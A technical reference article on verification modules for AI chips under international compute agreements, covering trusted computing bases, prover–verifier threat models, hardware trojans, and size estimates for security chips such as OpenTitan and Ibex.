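# How added functions enlarge the trusted base of AI chip verification modules

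## What a verification module is and what its trusted base contains

A verification module is a device in, on or beside an AI chip that produces evidence about the chip's use for someone other than the chip's owner. Researchers have proposed such devices so that states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, much as seals and cameras help inspectors monitor nuclear material. Most of the proposed equipment does not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated the ones that treaty verification most needs as the least mature.

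Suppose that the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping these two countries in mind as an example, and a limit on large training runs is one of the agreements it examines. A Chinese company runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Each chip carries a module that counts the chip's operations, and at the end of the month the modules send Washington a total below the limit. American officials have to decide whether to believe that total, even though they did not watch the work, the chips and modules are in a building that the other side controls, and the company may gain a great deal from a false number.

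### The prover and the verifier

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the computer security terms "prover" and "verifier" to treaties. The prover owns and runs the chips and wants to show that it is keeping the agreement. The verifier checks the evidence. A prover may be a company or a government, and a verifier may be a rival government or a third party such as an international agency. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that in many agreements each state would play both roles. For example, American data centres would send their totals to Beijing, and Chinese data centres would send theirs to Washington.

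The verifier worries that the prover will supply false evidence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists ways a prover might do this. Engineers could exploit a bug in the module's code, open the device and reset its counter, use a backdoor planted at the factory, or secretly wire together two clusters they had declared separate. As an example of similar deception, the paper cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to similar work.

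The prover fears that the module could steal its secrets or contain a hidden off switch. To be useful, the device has to sit close to what the prover most wants to protect, which is its training data, its code and its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes the worst case on both sides, that each party is a pact between a government and all its companies, and that the verifier is trying to steal these secrets. Petrie and Aarne describe sabotage triggered by a signal or a timer, and a subtler kind that introduces unpredictable errors into the prover's work. They compare the subtler kind to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

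These fears conflict, because a module with access to more information can also leak more. Neither party needs perfection, though. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the concept of a covert adversary, who cheats only if nobody will notice. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from exposure and *G* the gain from cheating, then cheating is no longer worthwhile once *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. Cankaya concedes that attribution is the weak point. A failed check may come from fraud or from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and a cheat who can plausibly blame the cosmic ray has less to fear.

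### Hashes, signatures, nonces and firmware

Every design uses a few tools from cryptography, including hash functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Nobody can work out the data from the hash either, unless the data are easy to guess. A prover can therefore hand over the hash of a confidential record today and show the record itself later, perhaps only inside a secure facility. If the record has the same hash, the prover has not altered it. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

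A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signing device holds a private key, a secret number, and computes the signature from the key and the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result but cannot produce a new signature. The check establishes only that somebody who held the private key signed this message. Whoever extracts the key from a chip can therefore make the chip appear to be somewhere else, which is why Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main security issue in remote location checks.

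A signature alone also does not prevent replay. A prover could save an honest report from March and send it again in June. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the module signs it together with the report. An old report would contain the wrong nonce. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes security blocks inside the chip that check signed licences before they permit work. There the chip supplies the nonce instead, so that its owner cannot reuse an old licence.

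Firmware is the code that runs a device at its lowest level. Many devices accept firmware only if it has the manufacturer's signature, a check called secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on this check, in which an attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the check so that an unprotected device accepts the forgery.

### What the trusted base contains

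The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. For a verification module, it is more useful to define the trusted base as all the circuitry, firmware and stored secrets whose failure or compromise would make the module's evidence false or leak the prover's secrets. In most designs it has seven parts.

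- The logic counts, compares, hashes and signs. A faulty counter yields a wrong total with a perfectly valid signature on it.
- The memory holds running totals and recent records, and anyone who can reset it can erase a violation.
- The firmware decides what the logic does, so whoever can replace it controls the report.
- The keys give the report its authority. With a copy of the private key, an ordinary computer can impersonate the module.
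- The clock dates the records. If it runs slow, an expired licence stays valid.
- The random number source supplies nonces and keys. A prover who can predict it can prepare answers in advance, and a verifier who can steer it may be able to smuggle stolen data out inside numbers that look random.
- The enclosure keeps probes and tools away from all the rest.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on its job. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody opened it, which Petrie and Aarne consider enough for verifying what a chip has done. A promise about future use requires a stronger enclosure, because a state that openly abandons the treaty does not mind leaving traces. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which tampering makes the device wipe its keys and, optionally, blow microscopic fuses that permanently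 ruin the AI chip. The design keeps this mechanism entirely separate from the module's processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This answers the prover's fear of an off switch, provided the prover believes the two are separate.

### Who has to trust which part

The word "trusted" misleads newcomers because it means that somebody relies on a part, not that the part is trustworthy. TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes the same warning, that trusted parts are critical to security but not necessarily secure. If a clock is in the trusted base, the evidence is worthless when the clock is wrong.

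A part is mutually trusted if both parties must rely on it, and unilaterally trusted if only one must. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that shows the difference, designed for the link between a data centre and the outside world. A processor trusted by the verifier computes hashes of the traffic and sends them out over an optical fibre. The prover has good reason to suspect that the processor sends other data too, so a passive splitter, essentially two strands of glass fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything that leaves. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, and a mismatch shows that the processor sent something other than the correct hashes. The prover therefore has to trust only the splitter, which both parties can examine under a microscope, and not the processor.

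Cankaya and colleagues handle random numbers similarly. Each party's device picks a number and hands over a commitment to it before either number is revealed. The system then combines the two numbers bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose honestly, so the two states don't need a random number source they both trust.

The main reason for these precautions is the hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It can enter through a circuit block bought from a supplier, or when one die is swapped for another during packaging, and no software update can remove it. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers altered only the dopants, the trace impurities that give silicon its electrical behaviour, without adding gates or changing the layout. Cankaya describes the result as nearly impossible to detect even with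 an electron microscope. Harack and colleagues note that the techniques that might reveal the full structure of a leading-edge chip would destroy it, so the parties can examine only samples this way and must infer the rest. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available countermeasures and found no single one sufficient.

Researchers disagree about whether two rivals could trust the same processor. Petrie and Aarne think they could come to rely on one if its design were public and inspectors compared randomly chosen chips with that design. They also suggest using three processors from different makers so that two can outvote a third, but they admit that each extra maker is another party who might sabotage the chip. Cankaya wants the field to give mutually trusted general-purpose processors very low priority. He points out that nuclear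 arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely minimal custom chips. Both camps can therefore accept that rivals might trust a very small circuit, but they disagree about how much more a module could contain before that trust fails.

### Where a module can sit

The closest place for a module is the die, the piece of silicon that carries the AI chip's own circuits. A module there can observe signals that never leave the chip, which are hard for attackers to alter, but the chip's designer has to build it in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in modules would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counted from the day a manufacturer starts work. A module can also be a chiplet, a separate small die beside the main one, or part of the memory stacks that hold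 the weights during a computation.

The network card sits further out and carries traffic between a server and the rest of its cluster. Operators can already replace it with another maker's card, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks. Petrie and Aarne use the term "interlock" when all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through the module. A plug-in card, or the control module that manages the server, is easier to replace, but it lies off the main data path and an attacker can more easily feed it false readings.

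The module can also be on the cable, as a network tap that copies or hashes traffic without interpreting it. It has access only to what travels between machines, not to what happens inside them. Harack and colleagues think hardware outside the chip might need only several months of focused effort. An older manufacturing process is good enough for most such jobs, and rival states could perhaps jointly run a production line that uses one.

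### What proposals ask of it

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them include verification mechanisms on the chip, and the same four include mechanisms off it. Kill switches appear in four, and licences that the chip's firmware checks offline appear in three. Across the wider literature, the functions that designers want from a module come to roughly these:

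- Attestation: answer a fresh challenge with a signed statement of the device's identity and state.
- Logging: keep a record of what the chip ran, in a form that nobody can quietly rewrite.
- Timekeeping: date events, so that a rule about a given month applies to that month.
- Location checks: show roughly where the chip is, for instance from the time a signed reply takes to reach a known server.
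- Compute accounting: total the operations behind a model, or show that declared work uses up a data centre's capacity.
- Workload classification: tell training from the everyday running of a finished model, or AI from other computing.
- Rule updates: accept new rules only if the agreed parties have signed them.
- Enforcement: refuse or limit work that breaks a rule or lacks a licence.

Some authors would add more functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes checks on how many chips an operator has connected, and Petrie and colleagues would have the module run safety tests on models without revealing the model or the test.

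A treaty could reasonably include any function on the list, but one or both states would then have to rely on any logic, key or clock that the function adds to the trusted base. For each function, the treaty's drafters would need to know what it adds to the trusted base, how much of its work could run on equipment outside it, and which violations the verifier could no longer detect if that work moved there.

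## Why size matters and when a function can be moved out

Security engineers have argued for small trusted bases since the 1970s. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its stricter ratings require a reference monitor, a mechanism that decides whether a program may read or change a given file. The monitor must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. At level B3, designers must also keep anything not needed for protection out of the trusted base.

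The same reasoning applies to a verification module. Any trusted part can contain a flaw or a trojan, and larger, more complex parts take more effort to inspect or to prove that they work. Removing a function should therefore make the rest of the module easier to check.

### Where flaws and trojans can sit

Flaws in complex parts are well documented. Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing a Smartphone’s TCB for Security-Critical Programs*, count about 1,700 reported vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel since 2016. They also list successful attacks on trusted execution environments, the protected areas that processor makers built so sensitive programs wouldn't have to rely on the operating system.

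Their alternative is OctopOS, an operating system for a phone in which each job has its own processor and memory. The processors share almost no hardware and exchange messages through small circuits called mailboxes. A banking program can reserve the screen and the network connection for a minute, confirm that it has exclusive use of them, and keep them until the time runs out. The part of the device that has to withstand hostile input shrinks to the program, the root of trust, and four simple hardware components. Yao and colleagues wrote the four components in 1,630 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and 800 lines of Python. They proved 20 theorems about the components and found a logic error in the process. The prototype's extra processors and memory would need about 166 million transistors, or 1–2% of a modern phone chip.

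Rival states could not use this short list as it stands, because it counts only components that must fend off hostile input. It omits the processors because an attacker cannot reach them while a sensitive program is using them, but they must still contain no planted backdoor. An earlier version of the paper, *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022), suggests meeting that condition through testing, published source code and attestation. That might satisfy a phone owner, but a trojan added at the foundry appears in neither the source code nor the attestation. Scher and Thiergart think most security work need not consider hardware backdoors, but an agreement between states must account for them, given what states are capable of. For a treaty, the OctopOS processors and memories would belong in the trusted base too.

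### How the effort of inspection grows

The best measurements of proof effort come from software. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed proofs about seL4, a small operating system kernel, and two other large projects. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proved, so a statement twice as long needed about four times as much proof. In hardware, the OctopOS team needed 3,000 lines of verification code even for its four small components.

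Size also matters for physical tests. One common method compares a suspect chip's power consumption with that of a chip known to be clean. According to *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), this method typically misses trojans more than three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. Even if the limit is four orders of magnitude, a trojan of a million transistors could go undetected in a chip with ten billion. In a circuit of 100,000 transistors, it would have to be smaller than about ten.

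A gate count can still understate the work of inspecting a module, because different circuits can look alike. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared cells from four manufacturing processes using electron microscope images. In the most advanced process, 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells performed different operations but had identical patterns of visible contacts. The 40 and 90 nanometre processes had one such pair each, and the 65 nanometre process had none. The researchers expect the problem to get worse in newer processes. A module on the AI chip's own die has to use the chip's leading-edge process, but a separate module can use an older one that is easier to inspect.

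### Trojans that add no gates

The dopant trojan, which alters only the impurities in the silicon, is the most direct challenge to the idea that small chips are safe. Becker and colleagues swapped the type of dopant in a few regions of an inverter, a gate that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. This connected the inverter's output permanently to the supply voltage, so that it always gives a 1. The wires and the outlines of the transistors did not change.

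"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" describes a trojan in a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a changing counter with a changing key to produce 128 random bits at a time. The trojan freezes most bits of the counter and key at values the attacker knows, leaving only *n* bits to vary. The output still looks random because it is encrypted, and it passed the chip's self-test and NIST's statistical tests. If *n* is 32, the attacker has about four billion possibilities to try, which is little work for a computer. In a verification module, the prover could use such a trojan to guess the private key and forge reports.

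Cankaya's description of dopant changes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope is too pessimistic. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues stripped a chip built on the same principle down to its contact layer and could distinguish all the dopant combinations, though they needed up to 16 times as many images as for a metal layer. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) still considers detection extremely difficult in practice, especially in large designs made with the latest processes. *CRESS* (2026), a system for scoring such attacks, rates the complexity of this one as high. It notes that a foundry would have to alter only one mask, the stencil for one layer of the chip, but would first have to locate the right gates and work out what they do.

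An attacker can therefore compromise a small chip without adding any gates. However, taking sixteen times as many images may be affordable for a small circuit but not for an AI chip, so dopant trojans are another reason to keep the circuit small. Even then, inspectors could examine only a sample of the chips.

An attacker may not even need to alter the dopants. Dorschel and colleagues took the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and replaced a few cells with lookalikes that compute the opposite result. Two replacements in the 28 nanometre version, or three in the 65 nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read the keys in protected memory. The team worked with layout files and published images and did not manufacture the altered chips. The trojan is also crude, since it would be exposed as soon as a program tried something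 forbidden and succeeded. As a defence, the researchers barred the nine confusable cell types from the 28 nanometre design, which increased its area by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design.

### Valuable keys and programmable logic

Even a perfectly inspected core has a weakness because it holds the most valuable secret. *Protocols for a two-tiered trusted computing base* (Moreira-Sanchez, Ryan and Garcia, 2022) divides a network device's trusted base into two tiers. A small, hardened processor protects the long-term keys and signs attestations. A larger tier runs richer services, and the small processor checks its code at startup and while it runs. If the larger tier fails, the small processor can detect the problem and force a restart, but no other tier can do the same for the small processor. The paper's security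 proofs assume that the small processor's secrets do not leak and that no attacker interferes when the manufacturer first loads it. Two rival states would have to establish that both assumptions hold, and microscope images of the logic cannot show whether somebody copied a key at the factory.

This means that the parties need to examine how the signing key was made and loaded as carefully as they examine the circuit. It isn't a reason to prefer a larger core, because the key is equally valuable there and there are more ways to reach it.

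Programmable logic is a more serious problem when a trusted base is measured in gates. A fixed circuit that counts operations does only that, but a firmware update can completely change what even a modest processor does without changing its gates. Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues observe that flexible protected environments have a larger attack surface than security chips with a fixed set of commands, although the fixed chips are slow and hard to update. The designers of OctopOS chose not to use programmable hardware to separate its processors, because they would then have had to trust whatever set the boundaries.

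Proofs can cover firmware. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes proofs about seL4 that extend to its binary machine code. Such proofs assume the processor is correct, and the Ibex trojan attacks that assumption. A fixed counter has no privilege check for such a trojan to break. A measure of a trusted base therefore has to include its gates, its firmware and the people who can change that firmware.

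### Combining imperfect checks

Ilhan and colleagues examined threats from design through manufacture. They found no single technique sufficient, so they recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They also recommend that neutral third parties carry out the verification and that companies be able to share manufacturing data in ways that protect their secrets. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) supports their caution with earlier experiments, which tested defences against four kinds of trojan on more than 60 chip layouts. Every defence then available left the designs open to attack, and some had no effect.

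For critical chips, Dorschel and colleagues would start by strictly controlling who can change the design files and excluding cells that could be mistaken for one another. Routine electrical tests come next. Microscopy costs much more, so they would add images that reveal dopants only where the stakes justify the expense. They admit that no practical defence works against a foundry with unlimited freedom to cheat. A state whose rival hosts the foundry has to consider something close to that case. For a whole data centre, Scher and Thiergart think it is unclear what would give both sides confidence, and that the work might take years of collaboration.

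The case for a small trusted base is therefore mainly about cost. Two states might be able to afford every layer of inspection for a circuit of some thousands of gates, but almost certainly not for an entire AI chip. However, removing a function helps only if whatever replaces it is simpler. A module that sends work outside has to accept the results, and the code that reads them is a new place to attack, so replacing a simple function with a complicated interface makes the trusted base worse.

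### Four questions

The test below is this reference's own synthesis. It asks four questions about any function that a treaty might place in a module:

1. Must the module take a measurement at the chip, at that moment?
2. Does the function need a secret?
3. Must it act at once?
4. Can something simpler than the function itself check its output later?

A function has to stay in the module if it depends on measurement, immediate action or a secret that outsiders must not learn. The first two conditions come from the reference monitor, which has to be present at every access. A signal is lost if it isn't recorded when it occurs, and an operation can't be blocked once it has finished. Often only part of a function needs to stay. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, taps hash a data centre's traffic as it passes, because this can't be done afterwards. An auditor can later demand the data behind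 a hash, and a separate facility carries out the complicated checks.

If the verifier has to check the final result anyway, adding trusted circuitry to the module for every intermediate step helps little. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at MIT that checked every packet on every link. One gateway computer occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, between the link checks, and gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files with old printed listings. Only a check on the finished file, by the computer that was going to use it, would have caught the error reliably.

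In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of program checking. A checker examines a program's answer to one input and, if the answer is wrong, rejects it with high probability. It does not try to prove that the program is always right. Blum wanted checkers to run much faster than the programs they check, partly so that the checkers would have to work differently and be less likely to repeat the programs' mistakes.

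Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in *Verifiable ASICs*, applied a similar idea to chips. A fast chip from an untrusted factory does a computation and produces a mathematical proof that the result is right, and a slower trusted chip checks the proof. This is useful because a factory that a state trusts may produce chips that are orders of magnitude slower or more expensive. The proof covers only the result, so the fast chip could still leak the data it works on.

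A function can be moved out of the module even if the only way to check its result is to repeat the whole computation. The verifier then has to do that on equipment it trusts, or accept the result without checking it.

### Sorting a list inside or outside

Suppose a module has recorded the sizes of one million computing jobs, and the treaty requires a list sorted by size so that inspectors can ask about the largest jobs. The module had to record the sizes as the jobs ran, but the sorting can wait until the monthly report is due. Sorting needs no key. The sizes may be confidential, so the prover's own computer should do the sorting. The remaining question is whether the module can check the sorted list more simply than it could produce one.

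Sorting a million numbers inside the module would take about 8 megabytes of trusted memory, at 8 bytes per number, and some 20 million comparisons. If the prover sorts them outside the module, a checker reads the sorted list once and confirms that no number is smaller than the one before it. The checker must also confirm that the list contains the original numbers, since a dishonest prover could drop the largest job and repeat a smaller one.

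For this the module picks a random number *z* and keeps it secret. If the original numbers are *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ and the returned numbers are *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ, it computes two products:

*A* = (*z* − *a*₁)(*z* − *a*₂)…(*z* − *a*ₙ)

*B* = (*z* − *b*₁)(*z* − *b*₂)…(*z* − *b*ₙ)

The order of the factors doesn't change the product, so a correctly sorted list always gives *A* = *B*. Suppose the prover is given the list 5, 2, 9 and returns 2, 5, 5. The returned numbers are in order, but with *z* = 20 the first product is 15 × 18 × 11 = 2,970 and the second is 18 × 15 × 15 = 4,050, so the module rejects the list.

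To stop the products from growing, the module keeps only their remainders after division by a large prime *p*, which must be larger than every size. Two lists of *n* numbers that differ can then give the same product for at most *n* − 1 of the *p* possible values of *z*. With a million numbers and *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, a false list passes with a probability below one in two trillion. The module needs to store only *z*, the two products, the previous number and a count, which together take about 40 bytes. It can update *A* as each job finishes, so it doesn't need to store the original list.

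The check saves an enormous amount of memory, but it needs about two million multiplications, and therefore a circuit that multiplies large numbers. Unlike sorting, it also needs a secret number, *z*. A prover who learned *z* in advance could choose false sizes that leave the product unchanged, so the random number source has to stay in the trusted base.

The module also can no longer produce the list itself. If the prover's computer returns a false list or none, the module can report the failure but cannot supply the correct order. The treaty would have to specify what happens then, for example that a missing list counts as a violation after a fixed number of days.

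## How large existing security chips are

The module saves 8 megabytes of memory by not sorting the list itself, but it needs a multiplier instead. The memory would take about 384 million transistors, because ordinary on-chip memory has six per bit. *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* (Abdulrahman, Oberhansl et al., 2024) reports that the unit containing the 64-bit multiplier in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has 13,376 standard cells, which is perhaps 100,000 transistors. These transistor counts exaggerate how much inspection effort is saved by replacing the memory with a multiplier, because the memory repeats one small pattern 64 million times, while the multiplier has many kinds of cell and irregular wiring.

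### Units of size

Engineers usually measure the size of digital logic in gate equivalents (GE). One GE is the area of a two-input NAND gate, which has four transistors. A circuit's size in GE is its area divided by the area of that gate in the same manufacturing process. This removes most of the effect of the process, so engineers can roughly compare designs from different factories.

A chip's size in gate equivalents (GE) still depends on the software that turns the design into gates. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, lists the smallest version of its Ibex processor at 16,850 GE with a free tool and about 15,000 GE with a commercial one. Cell counts are a cruder measure because they count large and small cells the same.

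Writers often leave memory out of transistor counts without saying so. Columbia University's *Chip Specifications* lists about 500,000 transistors for a small processor chip with 64 kilobytes of memory. That memory alone would need about 3.1 million, so the 500,000 figure presumably covers only the logic.

Die area, in square millimetres, determines much of a chip's price and how much surface an inspector has to photograph. But the same circuit takes up less area in a newer process, where it may also be harder to inspect.

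Memory needs to be measured separately, in bits or KiB (1,024 bytes). It often takes up most of a security chip, but its regular pattern lets an inspector compare each cell with its neighbours. The circuits around it are less regular. According to OpenTitan's datasheet for its second-generation chip, the main memory stores 7 check bits with every 32 bits of data and scrambles both data and addresses. With the check bits, 128 KiB of data takes up 156 KiB of storage.

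Size can also be measured in lines of hardware description, the code from which software generates the circuit. OpenTitan advertises more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, but that total covers "Digital Design and Verification", which includes code that only tests the design, so it cannot be compared with the 1,630 lines that describe the four trusted components of OctopOS. Lines are also a poor guide to area, since a designer can enlarge a memory many times over by changing one number. Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* that scripts generate parts of OpenTitan from templates and configuration files, so the count also depends on whether it includes the templates or their output.

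None of these measures covers firmware. OpenTitan's first-generation chip has 32 KiB of read-only memory (ROM) for startup code and 1,024 KiB of flash memory for firmware that the chip's owner can replace. A useful description of a trusted base would therefore give its logic in GE, its memory in KiB, its firmware size and its manufacturing process.

### From a processor core to a phone chip

Ibex is a 32-bit processor core that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. lowRISC's four versions range from 16,850 to 66,020 GE without memory. The largest adds memory protection and extra bit-manipulation instructions to the 32,480 GE version, which roughly doubles its size. The 26,600 GE version is the only one whose verification status lowRISC marks green, and the smallest is marked red. Even the smallest is far larger than the 6502, the 1970s processor that arms control researchers have used.

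Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers build into larger chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Hardware Spec* gives it 48 KiB of ROM, 128 KiB of memory for instructions and another 128 KiB for data. These figures leave out the on-die clock, the fuses that store secrets and the source of random numbers, which CHIPS Alliance's *Integration Spec* requires the surrounding chip to provide. Under a treaty, the trusted base would have to include all of these parts.

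lowRISC's *OpenTitan* describes several OpenTitan designs: Earl Grey, a stand-alone chip; Darjeeling, which goes inside a larger chip; and Peppermint, for small devices such as wearables. Earl Grey can do everything in the specification for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the standard security chip in personal computers, so a TPM need not be larger than Earl Grey.

Earl Grey's total size in GE can only be estimated. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes additions to OTBN, the engine that OpenTitan uses for digital signatures. They total 604,000 GE, or 99% of the engine's previous size, which implies that it had about 610,000 GE. Ciani and colleagues found that OTBN took up about 11% of the OpenTitan design they laid out, so that whole design would have about 5.5 million GE. Because this estimate combines figures from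 different processes, it is only an order of magnitude.

The OctopOS estimate implies that a whole modern phone chip has 8 to 17 billion transistors, more than 100,000 times as many as the smallest Ibex.

| Design | Size | What the figure covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash circuit on its own | – | – | Missing |
| Ibex, smallest version | 16,850 GE | Logic only | Published by lowRISC |
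| Ibex, largest version | 66,020 GE | Logic only | Published by lowRISC |
| Columbia University's processor chip | 500,000 transistors, or about 125,000 GE | Probably logic only | Transistors published, GE derived |
| OTBN, first generation | About 610,000 GE | Logic and 12 KiB of memory | Derived from lowRISC |
| TPM or smart card chip | – | – | Missing |
| Caliptra | 304 KiB | ROM, instruction and data memory | Published by CHIPS Alliance; GE missing |
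| Earl Grey, first generation | 740,101 cells | Logic only | Published by Abdulrahman and colleagues |
| Earl Grey, research version | 1.7 mm² at 22 nanometres, or about 5.5 million GE | Logic and memory, without analog parts | Area published by Ciani and colleagues, GE derived |
| Darjeeling | 1 MiB | Shared memory only | Published by OpenTitan; GE missing |
| OctopOS, added hardware | 166 million transistors | Extra processors and memory | Published by Yao and colleagues |
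| Modern phone chip | 8–17 billion transistors | Whole chip | Derived from Yao and colleagues |
| AI accelerator | – | – | Missing |

"Missing" means that the table lacks a figure, though one may have been published. The order is approximate because the rows use different units.

### What each part of OpenTitan costs

Ciani and colleagues laid out Earl Grey's digital circuits as part of a larger chip for uses such as drones and industrial automation. OpenTitan takes up 1.7 of the chip's 7.28 square millimetres. They describe this as about 30%, but their figures give 23%.

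| Part of the research version | Main job | Share of OpenTitan's area |
|---|---|---|
| Flash controller and its memory | Stores replaceable firmware | About 35% |
| OTBN | Public-key cryptography, including signatures | About 11% |
| AES, HMAC and KMAC engines | Encryption, hashing and message authentication | At most 3.9% each |
| Added data mover and buffer | Speeds up transfers; not part of Earl Grey | Less than 5% |
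| Everything else | Processor, main memory, ROM, life-cycle control, random numbers and peripherals | At least 37%, derived |

The largest item is therefore firmware storage. It is unusually large here because the team had no flash memory for this manufacturing process and imitated it with ordinary memory. Even after they cut the main storage to 64 kilobytes, the flash controller takes up three times as much area as the signature engine.

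The processor is probably one of the smaller parts. Earl Grey runs two copies of Ibex in lockstep so that a difference between them reveals a fault. Two copies of the largest version in lowRISC's table would take about 132,000 GE, or some 2% of the estimated total, excluding the instruction cache. The processor matters because the firmware it runs can control most of the other parts.

Ciani and colleagues suggest removing OTBN when space is short. Secure boot still works without it, because the processor can run signature software instead, though more slowly. Removing OTBN would save about 11% of the area but move more work into firmware. It may also make the chip more vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which someone with access to a device works out its key from its power consumption or a similar signal. lowRISC recommends using OTBN wherever resistance to these attacks matters. This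 resistance is very important for a verification module, because the prover has the module in its own building.

OTBN's share of Earl Grey is also larger if memory is left out. Abdulrahman and colleagues counted 149,931 cells in OTBN and 740,101 in all of Earl Grey's logic, so OTBN makes up about 20% of the logic. For an inspector who finds regular memory easy to check, that share may be more informative than the 11% that includes memory.

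No comparable breakdown exists for life-cycle control, the random number source or the individual peripherals. The life-cycle controller switches functions on or off as the chip moves from factory testing to normal use. If it failed, someone could reopen a debugging port on a finished chip. According to OpenTitan's chip specification, the random number source starts with physical noise from an analog circuit, which designers have to adapt to the manufacturing process. lowRISC notes that such analog parts, and the memories supplied by the factory, are typically proprietary. Two states could therefore read all of OpenTitan's public code and still not have the complete design of the finished chip.

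The research version avoided this problem by leaving out the analog parts. It uses a simple shift register instead of physical noise, so anyone who knows the register's starting state can predict its output. It also uses fixed memory instead of fuses and always starts in a test state with debugging enabled. These shortcuts are reasonable for research, but a verification module could not use any of them, so the research version's area of 1.7 square millimetres is not the size of a secure chip.

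Attestation needs only a small part of what the first-generation Earl Grey chip contains, and the peripherals are the easiest part to cut. They include four UART serial ports, three I2C interfaces for connecting other chips, a USB port and a pattern generator. A module that only receives challenges and returns signed reports might need a single connection.

### What post-quantum signatures add

OpenTitan's second generation is a measured example of a new requirement enlarging a trusted component. Large quantum computers could break the signatures in common use, including RSA. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's transition to side-channel resilient post-quantum cryptography* explains that longer keys do not solve the problem, so designers have to replace the algorithms. NIST approved a set of replacements in August 2024. The first Earl Grey chip can already check one kind of post-quantum signature at startup.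 The second is to add ML-DSA, which produces signatures, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key.

Memory accounts for about 80% of the added area. OTBN's data memory grows from 4 to 32 KiB, which adds about 440,000 GE, and its instruction memory doubles from 8 to 16 KiB, which adds about 50,000 GE. Three pieces of new logic add about 115,000 GE. lowRISC calls the memory figures rough estimates.

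The chip would have needed far more data memory without the new logic. A version of ML-DSA with side-channel protection at first needed 164 KiB to produce a signature. lowRISC's engineers reduced this to less than 32 KiB by recalculating large tables of numbers instead of storing them and by packing 24-bit numbers tightly together. Recalculation takes time, so they gave OTBN instructions that process eight numbers at once and a direct link to the chip's hashing engine.

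These two additions take up about 58,000 GE and helped to avoid about 132 KiB of memory, which would have taken up about 2 million GE by lowRISC's estimate for data memory. A manufacturer that pays for area would clearly accept this exchange. Inspectors gain less because the exchange replaces regular memory with irregular logic, but it probably favours them too, since the avoided memory is more than thirty times the size of the added logic.

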